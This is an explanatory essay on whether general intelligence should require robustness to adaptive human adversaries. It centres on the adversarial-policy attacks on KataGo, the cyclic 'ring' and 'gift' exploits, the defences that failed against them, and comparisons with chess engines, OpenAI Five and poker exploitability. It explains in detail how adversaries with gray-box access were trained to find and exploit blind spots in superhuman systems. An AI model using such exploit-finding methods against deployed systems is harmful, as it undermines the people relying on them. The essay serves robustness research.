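# Should resistance to adaptive human adversaries be part of the definition of general intelligence?

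## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether a system would count as AGI if it outperformed every human under ordinary conditions but lost to a person who had studied it and found a trick. The standard example is KataGo, a freely available program that plays the board game Go far better than the best human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to find KataGo's blunders, and it found a trick simple enough for a person to learn. One member of the team, Kellin Pelrine, ranked one level below the top amateurs, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. Pelrine studied the second program's games and then, without computer help, beat a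 KataGo-based bot in 14 of 15 games on a public Go server. The team's online record, *Human games*, describes the bot as the strongest on that server at the time.

KataGo can only play Go, so nobody proposes it as an AGI. It matters because the same pattern might appear in a system with thousands of abilities, each superhuman under ordinary conditions but with a weakness that an adversary can exploit. Whether that system would count as generally intelligent depends on what "performance" means. The word has at least two meanings, and a system can perform very well by one and very badly by the other.

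### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how well a system does on tasks drawn from a stated distribution. Call the system $\pi$, and let $s(\pi,t)$ be its score on task $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tasks come from a distribution $D$, average-case performance is the mean score:

$$A(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\,[\,s(\pi,t)\,]$$

Worst-case performance is how well the system does on the task, or against the opponent, that suits it least within a stated set. Write $O$ for a set of opponents and $s(\pi,o)$ for the share of games the system wins against opponent $o$ in the long run. Then:

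$$W(\pi) = \min_{o \in O}\, s(\pi,o)$$

Suppose a game server has 1,000 players and pairs the system with them at random. The system wins 99.1% of its games against 999 of them, but only 1% against the remaining player, who knows an exploit, meaning a repeatable way of making this particular system fail. Its average win rate is (999 × 0.991 + 0.01) / 1,000, or 99.0%, and its minimum is 1%. Banning the exploiter would raise the average by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

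Now suppose the exploiter explains the trick on the server's forum, and 500 of the 1,000 players start using it. The system hasn't changed and the minimum is still 1%, but the average drops to 50%. The average depends on the distribution as well as the system, and people who gain from the system's failures can shift the distribution.

Worst-case performance is also harder to measure than average performance. A few hundred random samples usually give a decent estimate of a mean. But *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. Someone trying to cause the failure may find it quickly. Even after a determined search, though, the lowest score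 against the opponents tested is only an upper limit on worst-case performance, because an untested opponent may push the true figure lower.

Theoretical computer scientists have long used the worst case as their default. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) explains that they consider a problem hard if some instances of it are hard, even if the typical instance is easy. Researchers in classical machine learning instead came to test systems on new examples from the same source as the training data. Some of the disagreement about AGI comes from this difference between the two fields.

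### What makes an adversary adaptive

An adaptive adversary is an opponent who watches how a system behaves and changes tactics until the system fails. Such an adversary chooses attacks after seeing the finished system. This order matters because a developer who knows the list of attacks before building the system can prepare for exactly those attacks. Carlini and colleagues say that testing a defence against attacks that ignore its details has "very limited utility".

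Go again shows how much difference it can make whether an attacker is allowed to adapt. After KataGo's developer trained it on examples of the trick, the original attacking program stopped winning any games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then continued training the attacking program against the improved KataGo. This raised its win rate from 0% to 92% and used 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. Both percentages are correct for the same defended program, but the 0% measures its resistance only to an attacker that had not adapted to the defence.

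Adaptation can also happen inside a single test, when the adversary chooses a different attack for each input. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience against adversarial examples, sets out two error measures for a classifier facing a set $K$ of $k$ attacks. One takes the mean over the attacks and the other takes the worst attack on each input. In simplified notation, with $\ell_T(x)$ for the error on input $x$ under attack $T$:

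$$L_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{T \in K} \ell_T(x)\Big] \qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{T \in K} \ell_T(x)\Big]$$

Imagine three attacks, each of which fools an image classifier on 20% of images, and suppose the three sets of images do not overlap. The average error over attacks is 20%. An adversary who picks the right attack for each image fools the classifier on 60% of them, though no single attack does better than 20%. (The second measure still averages over images. Much of what the technical literature calls worst-case performance is a mixture of this sort, an average over situations of the worst thing an adversary can do in each.)

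### What a claim of robustness has to state

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps performing when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. It is a useless standard if it covers every conceivable opponent. Go is too complex for anyone to compute perfect play, so Wang and colleagues could assume before they started that KataGo had weaknesses. The same reasoning applies to every human champion. Scoring players by their worst result against any possible opponent would put KataGo, the world champion and a beginner all close to zero.

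The set of opponents therefore needs a limit, and the usual limit is an attack budget: the time, money, attempts, computing power and inside knowledge that an adversary is allowed. If $O_B$ is the set of opponents that somebody with budget $B$ could find or build, the quantity worth asking about is

$$W_B(\pi) = \min_{o \in O_B}\, s(\pi,o)$$

which can only fall or stay level as the budget grows. Carlini and colleagues point out that without stated assumptions of this kind, which security researchers call a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, add that evidence gathered under one kind of disturbance does not carry over to every other kind. At least five things need fixing before the word "robust" says anything.

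Attackers differ in how much access they have to the system they attack. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at outputs. Gray-box attacks cover the range between. Wang and colleagues worked in that range, since they could run KataGo's network on any position they liked but could not read its weights. Small differences in access can change the result. Tseng and colleagues note that anyone with white-box access to a Go program can copy it and win half the games against the original, with no training. As a rule, security researchers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because such secrets tend to leak.

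The number of attempts matters just as much. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. A trick that works 1% of the time has a 99.3% chance of working at least once in 500 tries. An attacker who needs only one success may therefore take just an afternoon longer to break a system that fails 1% of the time than one that fails 99% of the time.

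The adversary's money and computing power also have to be stated. Tseng and colleagues define training-compute robustness as the least computing power needed to train an opponent that beats the system at a given rate. Wang and colleagues needed less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Any such figure is an upper bound, because a method that needs less may exist. The computing power each side uses during play has to be stated too, since most Go programs play better when they search longer. Tseng and colleagues treat how quickly a system's play against a given adversary improves with longer search as another kind of robustness, the ability to catch one's own mistakes given time.

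It also matters whether the system is frozen, meaning that it does not learn between attempts, because an exploit that works once on a frozen system can be reused. Wang and colleagues assumed a frozen opponent, which is the common case for deployed models. This complicates comparison with people, because a human professional who had lost two games to the same odd manoeuvre would presumably watch for it in the third, while a frozen program would not have learned from its losses. KataGo's developer did later add the losing positions to its training, so whether KataGo counts as frozen depends on whether "the system" means one fixed version or the program together with the people who maintain it. Developers of commercial language models often update them without announcement, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, complain that researchers frequently cannot tell which version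 they have tested.

Finally, failure needs a definition. In Go, it means losing the game. A malware detector fails when it lets a malicious program through, but flagging a harmless one may not count as failure. Failure is much harder to define for a chat model. Rando and colleagues observe that "harmful" output has no formal definition, and that many automated graders count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless. Two teams can attack the same model with the same inputs and report very different success rates because they graded the answers differently.

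### Three kinds of failure

Discussions of AI's weaknesses often run together three events that bear differently on intelligence.

A system may fail on unfamiliar inputs, as when a vision system trained in clear weather is used in fog, or when a sensor wears out. Owotogbe and colleagues class this as a matter of non-adversarial robustness, because nobody chose the fog in order to cause the error. *Metis AI* (2026), drawing on a survey of the field by Biggio and Roli, contrasts random drift in the data with an adversary's targeted exploitation of whatever regularity the current model relies on. The categories overlap, since an exploit often works by steering a system into situations that were rare in its training. But a rare situation has little effect on a system's average performance if it stays rare, and an adversary can make it come up in every game.

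A system may also lose to a stronger player without having any special flaw, as the second-best Go player in the world loses to the best. Wang and colleagues took care to exclude this possibility. They would have hesitated to call their program's wins an attack if they had found a more efficient way to train a better Go player.

The puzzling case is failure against a weaker player who has an exploit. It produces a cycle in which KataGo beats human professionals, the attacking program beats KataGo, and human amateurs beat the attacking program. Tony Wang, a novice at Go, played two games against the attacking program and won by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The program was using a poor model of its human opponent, though the team predicts that it would have lost even with a better one. Rankings rely on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. When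 that assumption fails, players can't be ordered on a single scale of strength, and you can't infer from a program's high ranking who can beat it.

Most of what an AGI would do has no ranking of players, so the idea needs restating for other work. Tseng and colleagues offer a definition that doesn't depend on a ranking. An all-seeing observer may stop the system at any moment and hand the decision to a person of ordinary skill in the field. If there are moments when that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better, the system is not "human-robust" in that environment. A system that passes is, in their words, "not just sometimes but consistently superhuman". Mistakes that people would also make don't count against the system, but the test is still strict because the observer chooses the moment.

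### Four positions

People who agree on every fact about KataGo can still disagree about what those facts imply for the definition of AGI. There are roughly four positions.

One position is that general intelligence requires robustness. On this view, a system that ordinary people can reliably defeat at a task has not matched people at that task, however well it performs on average, and a system with many such weaknesses is not generally intelligent. KataGo's record against champions would then show that it is very strong at Go, but it would not count as superhuman until ordinary people could no longer reliably beat it.

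Another view is that robustness should stay out of the definition but must be reported alongside capability. Carlini and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". *The Hawk Effect* develops the same idea by proposing two axes, one for competence at standard tasks and one for how much work an adaptive adversary must do to cause a failure. KataGo would score very high on the first axis and much lower on the second, and the two scores would stay separate.

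Robustness might instead be required only for milestones whose tasks involve opponents. Attackers tend to appear where they can profit from a system's mistakes, so a milestone for Go, spam filtering or negotiation would include resistance to exploits, while one for weather forecasting would not. For an AGI milestone, the answer would depend on how many human tasks involve opponents.

The remaining position is that robustness is not part of intelligence at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) supply a premise for it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, though they do not go that far themselves. They take general intelligence to be the ability to achieve many different goals in many different settings, and they argue that surprising errors do not on their own show that a system lacks it. Someone who holds the full position would treat Pelrine's 14 wins as a security matter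 and would still say, without qualification, that KataGo plays Go better than any human.

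## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple trick

How much Pelrine's wins should count against KataGo depends on what kind of mistake it made. That mistake is hard to understand without knowing a few rules of Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty points is alive, meaning safe from capture, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A surrounded group without two such points will die unless it captures some of the stones around it first. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

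KataGo picks its moves in the same general way as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. A neural network takes in the position and puts out a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search then plays out possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones and using the network to judge where they lead. Each step of the search is a "visit", and more visits make for stronger play. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network they attacked plays like a weak professional with no search and overtakes every human at around 128 visits per move. At 512 visits they put it more than 600 rating points above the top-ranked player, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 97 games in 100. (They got these numbers by chaining together results between different programs, which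 assumes that strength is transitive. Their own attack is a reason to be careful with that assumption.)

KataGo learned by playing against itself, which looks like good protection against tricks. Self-play should expose any weakness that is easy to find, and further training should remove it. In idealised versions of self-play, the program ends up with a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to beat with a trick.

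### Training an opponent for one program

Researchers froze a finished KataGo network and trained a second, much smaller network only on games against it. In ordinary self-play, a program learns from both sides' moves, but this adversary learned only from its own turns because they wanted it to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

The adversary also searched before moving. Its search differed from the usual method only in positions where it was KataGo's turn, which it ran through KataGo's own network, sampling the reply from the output. This step used the gray-box access. The prediction was imperfect because it assumed KataGo played without search.

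A network with random weights loses every game against a strong opponent, so it has little to learn from. The team therefore started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a later version each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the 2022 network playing without search, they raised KataGo's search in steps, from 2 visits per move to 131,072.

The whole process took about 2,200 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, against at least 15,900 for KataGo, which gives the figure of 14%. Most of the adversary's computing went on the last stages, where KataGo's long searches made every training game computationally intensive. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of the computing used to train KataGo, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

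### An early attack and an argument about scoring

The team's first successful adversary took much less compute to train than this, 0.13% of what KataGo's training used, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Many Go players were unimpressed. The adversary took one corner for itself and left stones scattered through the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The games used the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go, under which an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it, so the scattered stones wiped out most of KataGo's territory. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its final move that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, but it lost by an average of 86 once the adversary passed.

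People finish a game by agreeing which stones are dead, removing them and then counting, and by that convention KataGo would have won easily. According to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, some in the Go community dismissed the first draft of the research because it seemed to rely on quirks of one ruleset.

Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others, and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play, so it had lost at the game it was set up to play. This seems right about the software, but it is weak support for a claim about skill at Go, because a strong human might well have passed in the same position and been correct by human conventions. The attack also stopped working once KataGo searched even a little, at 32 visits per move, which is well short of superhuman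 strength.

A second attack was the better reply. The team patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass while it still had useful moves, and the passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. Running the same training procedure against the patched version then produced a quite different adversary.

### The cyclic attack

The new adversary wins by capturing stones, so it beats KataGo under any scoring convention. It first builds a small living group in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds this group, and its surrounding stones link up into a ring. The adversary then loosely surrounds the ring from outside. The ring is now in danger, because it has a living enemy group inside it and more enemy stones around it. KataGo usually has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere. The adversary fills the ring's liberties and captures all of it, after which KataGo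 can no longer win. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The win rate fell as KataGo searched longer, but not by enough to save it:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
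| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The claim that the attack wins over 97% of games at superhuman settings comes from the second row. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware and searches about 17,000 times as much as the adversary, which used 600 visits. This test had only fifty games, so the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even at 58% KataGo loses most of the time.

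More search helps. An expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found the right move in eight of them. But after training against opponents that searched longer, the adversary set its traps further ahead, and the average distance from KataGo's decisive mistake to the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4.

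David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation for the failure in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 LessWrong post. KataGo's network is convolutional, so at each layer a point on the board exchanges information only with its immediate neighbours. Such a network could learn to count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating, and the network counts the same liberties two or three times. A ring that is about to die then appears to have plenty of liberties left.

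Wu had evidence for this. When he opened the ring in a problem position but left the inner group surrounded, KataGo judged the position correctly. He also estimated that dangerous large rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the faulty count had hardly ever hurt KataGo's results in self-play. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

It is less surprising, then, that the adversary loses to amateurs, since what it has learned is specific to KataGo. The team put it on a public Go server for a month, and novices there beat it, as Tony Wang had. Giving it more than 600 visits per move didn't help and may have made it slightly worse, which is unusual for a Go program and suggests that its success owes little to reading ahead. KataGo beats human amateurs, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. This cycle was also unexpected, because earlier research had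 argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, so such cycles should occur mainly in weak play.

### People without computers, and other programs

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games with no head start for either side. He then gave the same bot a head start of three stones, then five, then nine, and won every time. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. In the KataGo game, he had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

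The trick is simple to describe, but carrying it out takes a good player. The LessWrong post explains the trick but warns readers that they probably can't use it, since Pelrine is roughly as strong at Go as an international master is at chess. Other strong players have managed it, including Nick Sibicky, who teaches Go on YouTube and demonstrated it in a video. People have used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai as well as Leela Zero.

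The trained adversary did less well against programs it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. One commenter on the LessWrong post concluded from these low rates that only KataGo had the flaw. A member of the research team replied that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would belong in the top 250, whereas this adversary loses to weak amateurs. Wu added that he had fed test positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and that all three misjudged rings as badly as KataGo did. The commenter withdrew the objection. At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues separately trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. The attacker won 65% of games against the copy at 800 visits, though it is not certain that the copy was stronger than the best humans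 at that setting.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it constantly for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this flaw before their program did. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's plain-language account, notes that the positions rarely come up when people play each other. After the program found the trick, people could use it without a computer's help.

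### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on a small share of self-play games, 0.08% at first, that started with a cyclic attack already under way. This training eventually stopped the original adversary from winning. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing time as they had originally, it won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

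Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences, each against attackers trained after the defence was complete. The first was KataGo's own, which mixed hand-built positions into training. For the second, the team alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new program with a different kind of network. The table gives their main results. The 27% figure comes from the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

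| Defence | Program attacked | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions | December 2023 network | 512 | 91% (gift attack) |
| | December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| | December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| | May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Repeated training | Version after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| | Same version, same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
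| | Same version, another attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different architecture | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks except the one in the top row, the "gift attack", are variations on the ring. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains the gift attack move by move. The adversary steers KataGo into placing a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo seems to plan to capture one back immediately, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses the extra turn to revive a dead group. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. According to Tseng and colleagues, the gift would have been pointless even without the rule. The attack still works at well over the 64 visits at which they judge this network to be superhuman, but it weakens faster than the cyclic attacks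 as search increases.

After repeated rounds of training, the final version of KataGo could beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds but still lost to new ones. A commenter on LessWrong had predicted a different failure, in which KataGo would learn to avoid rings in one corner, forget this when the attacker moved to the next, and continue round the board indefinitely. The new attackers instead built rings with a different shape or a different group inside. A human novice who has heard the danger explained can cope with all of these variations.

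Changing the architecture tested Wu's theory. In a vision transformer, any point on the board can exchange information with any other in a single layer, so the network doesn't have to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch, and with a long search it reached roughly the level of the best humans, winning two of three games against professionals. It still lost to cyclic attacks. At 512 visits it even lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. So convolution can't be the whole cause. Wu also blamed the rarity of rings in self-play, and this result doesn't rule that out. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play too, because training only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that they all avoid.

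The flaw may not be permanent. The defences increased the computing power needed for an attack, and the version trained for nine rounds was hard to beat with the attacker that took the least computing power to train, once that version searched for 4,096 visits. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, so a quicker way of finding attacks might allow far more rounds. But training each new attacker still took only a fraction of the computing power used to train its target, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the attacker has the advantage.

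The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and later evidence is more anecdotal. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports an August 2026 livestream by Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017. Ke said people can now beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. He described the method as messy play that the program follows passively until it collapses, and said it would certainly have beaten AlphaGo. That last claim can't be tested, because DeepMind retired AlphaGo after the 2017 match. The rest fits what Pelrine did, but Ke didn't report a series of games against a named version of any program.

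### The dispute over "superhuman"

The LessWrong post argues that the strongest Go programs probably aren't superhuman, because match results show that strong human players can reliably beat them. An earlier title called Go "unsolved". The author changed it after several commenters protested that a game is solved only when somebody has worked out perfect play, which nobody had ever done for Go.

A more serious objection concerned who had really beaten KataGo, since a similar program found the strategy, using considerable computing power, and a person, Pelrine, then carried it out. The author replied that a chess player who studies Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer and beats him with a move the computer found has still beaten Carlsen. The objector answered that the case would be borderline if the player had unlimited practice against a perfect simulation of Carlsen. The author seems to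 be right about KataGo, because it lost the games regardless of how Pelrine learned the strategy, though the source of that knowledge does affect how much credit Pelrine deserves.

The comparison with Carlsen fails because he can adapt between games. Another commenter expected Carlsen to have an answer ready if an opponent kept playing the same opening, whereas the KataGo bot was frozen, so Pelrine could use the same plan fifteen times. Wang and colleagues mention the same problem with ordinary rankings on Go servers, where people can play a bot repeatedly and adjust while the bot doesn't change.

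Pelrine faced a weaker KataGo than the one in the paper's most striking result, which used ten million visits. His opponent used 100,000, which is still hundreds of times more than KataGo needs to surpass the best humans in normal play.

KataGo is still much stronger than humans in normal play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start in both wins, which the headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values this head start at about 17 points, and Shin won the second game by four and a half. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. Even with these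 advantages, people in the Go world had thought that a single win would be a success.

The best player in the world needed two extra stones to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, but an amateur with the right trick could give an earlier version nine extra stones and still win. No single word easily describes both results. Adam Gleave, who managed the original project, told Scientific American that the team had started to write "typically superhuman". Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

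If "superhuman" is reserved for programs that no human can reliably beat, a program can lose the title without changing. Between 2019 and late 2022 everyone would have called KataGo superhuman, but it stopped qualifying once people learned how to beat it. A defender of the strict usage can consistently say that KataGo was never superhuman and nobody knew. But then no one can now confirm that any Go program is superhuman, because there may be a way to beat it that nobody has searched hard enough to find. The looser usage avoids this problem, but it allows a program to be called superhuman even while an amateur is beating it.

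### Whether greater strength removes such flaws

Some flaws disappear as a program improves. A KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random. By 2022 crude opponents like this had much less success, and a search of four visits was enough to counter them. The ring still worked against the improved program.

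Chess programs once calculated short tactical sequences better than any human but handled slow plans badly. Strong players could exploit this without computer help by locking the pawns together and preparing an attack too gradual for the search to reach, a style known as anti-computer chess. Garry Kasparov won a game this way in 2003 against the program X3D Fritz, which shuffled its pieces behind the blocked pawns while he advanced. In a 2008 blitz game, Hikaru Nakamura closed the position against Rybka, then the leading engine, and waited. Rybka evaluated its own position as better, so it gave up material to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule, and it eventually lost. Faster hardware, deeper search and better evaluation have since made such wins very rare. Engines still misjudge some fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, but they usually end up with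 a draw instead of a win, not a loss.

Greater strength seems to have removed this flaw from chess engines, largely because the danger lay further ahead than they could search, and a faster computer searches further. KataGo's network, by contrast, misjudges a ring of stones that is already on the board, and searching ten million visits only partly made up for that. The chess players were also looking for weaknesses by hand, a method that had found nothing comparable in KataGo in three years of public use. The record of chess engines against people would be stronger evidence if the engines had also withstood a program trained to beat them on a budget like Wang and colleagues'.

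OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, had a much shorter trial. A simpler one-against-one version had beaten leading professionals in 2017, but other players who tried it soon found ways to win, such as luring away the computer-controlled soldiers that both sides rely on until its defences fell. The five-player program was far stronger, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once.

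Greater strength had clearly made defeats rarer, but the program still lost within days of first playing the public. Some of the 29 teams that won may just have played very well. Others may have found a repeatable way to win, but four days was too short to learn whether the remaining 3,164 teams could have copied it.

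## Poker, where weakness to the best opponent can be measured

In the simplest kind of poker that people play competitively, researchers can work out how the best possible opponent would play against a program. This lets them calculate the program's worst-case performance exactly and compare it with the program's results in ordinary matches. Nobody can work out how such an opponent would play against OpenAI Five or KataGo, so nobody knows how badly it would beat them.

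### Equilibrium and exploitability

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. A strategy assigns a probability to every available action in every situation the player might face. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better on average by changing only their own strategy. A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but each player's average result is the same in all of them, and that result is called the value of the game.

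Write $u(\sigma,\tau)$ for the average winnings of a player who uses strategy $\sigma$ against an opponent who uses $\tau$, and $v$ for the value of the game to that player. The exploitability of $\sigma$ is

$$\text{expl}(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau}\, u(\sigma,\tau)$$

An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, because it earns at least $v$ on average whatever the opponent does. Apart from the subtraction of $v$, the formula is the worst-case score $W$, but it uses winnings instead of the win rate and includes every possible strategy in the set of opponents.

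In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the game's value is zero and the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, so the player loses an average of 0.1 points per round. No opponent can do better, so the player's exploitability is 0.1.

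The same player still beats an opponent who plays scissors 40% of the time and rock and paper 30% each. Against this opponent, rock gains 0.1 per round, paper loses 0.1 and scissors breaks even, so the player gains an average of 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.01 per round.

| Strategy | Against someone who always plays paper | Against someone who favours scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
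| 40% rock, 30% paper, 30% scissors | −0.1 | +0.01 | 0.1 |
| Always rock | −1 | +0.1 | 1 |

The most exploitable strategy wins the most from the weak opponent, and the least exploitable wins nothing. Low exploitability can't be enough for intelligence, since a die can achieve it by choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. Exploitability also describes a fixed strategy, so it suits systems that don't learn during play better than people, who would stop playing rock after a few losses to paper.

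Exploitability is more informative in poker than a worst-case score would be in Go, where champions and beginners would all score close to zero. A mistake in poker loses some number of chips on average, so a slightly imperfect strategy loses only a little, even to the best opponent.

### How limit hold'em was essentially solved

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the other player's bet) or raise. Each hand starts with two forced bets, the big blind and a small blind half its size. Heads-up limit hold'em has two players, fixed bet sizes and a cap on the number of raises.

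Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially" solved this version, which has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Their program, Cepheus, learned by playing against itself. For each action at each decision point, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much more it would have won by always taking that action there. On the next pass, it chose among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. Repeating this brings the two sides closer to equilibrium. The computation took 1,579 passes and ran on 200 computers for 68.5 days.

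KataGo also learned from self-play, but its training games hardly ever reached the positions that opponents later used to beat it. Cepheus's training covered the entire game on every pass, including situations that good players almost never reach.

The team then calculated how much the best possible opponent would win from the finished strategy. The answer was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (Poker researchers abbreviate a thousandth of a big blind to mbb.)

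To decide whether this was small enough, they imagined an opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, about 61 million hands in all. This opponent uses the best possible strategy against Cepheus and never makes a mistake. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck still affects the average over a lifetime. At 95% confidence, the smallest weakness that a lifetime of results could reveal is

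$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds}$$

or about 1.05 mbb per hand. Cepheus is just below this. After 70 years of perfect play, the opponent would still have at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind.

This threshold is a good model for a robustness requirement that a real system could meet. It sets the number of attempts the strongest possible opponent gets, defines failure as an average loss of chips, and fixes a standard of proof. It doesn't require perfection or depend on a list of known attacks. The team could also check by calculation that Cepheus met it, without waiting for someone to find a weakness.

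The threshold would need adjusting for other uses. It assumes one opponent working alone, but Cepheus's strategy is fixed, so 1,000 people who pooled their results could play a lifetime's worth of hands in under four weeks. It also measures whether anyone could notice the weakness, which matters less when a single failure is very harmful.

Playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each only breaks even on average, but Cepheus's cautious strategy wins because poker players often make mistakes that lose chips to any sound opponent. Cepheus profits from these mistakes without adapting to anyone. The team put it online, and the extended 2017 version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* reports that, among visitors who played at least 500 hands, the strongest fifth lost 87 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Professionals commonly aim to win about 50 mbb per hand from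 a weaker opponent.

### Close matches between exploitable programs

Researchers had previously compared poker programs mainly by playing them against each other. The 2017 paper gives exact exploitability figures for several older programs from the University of Alberta and also reports how they did against Cepheus, in mbb per hand:

| Program | Loss to its best possible opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
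|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37.1 | 9.2 |

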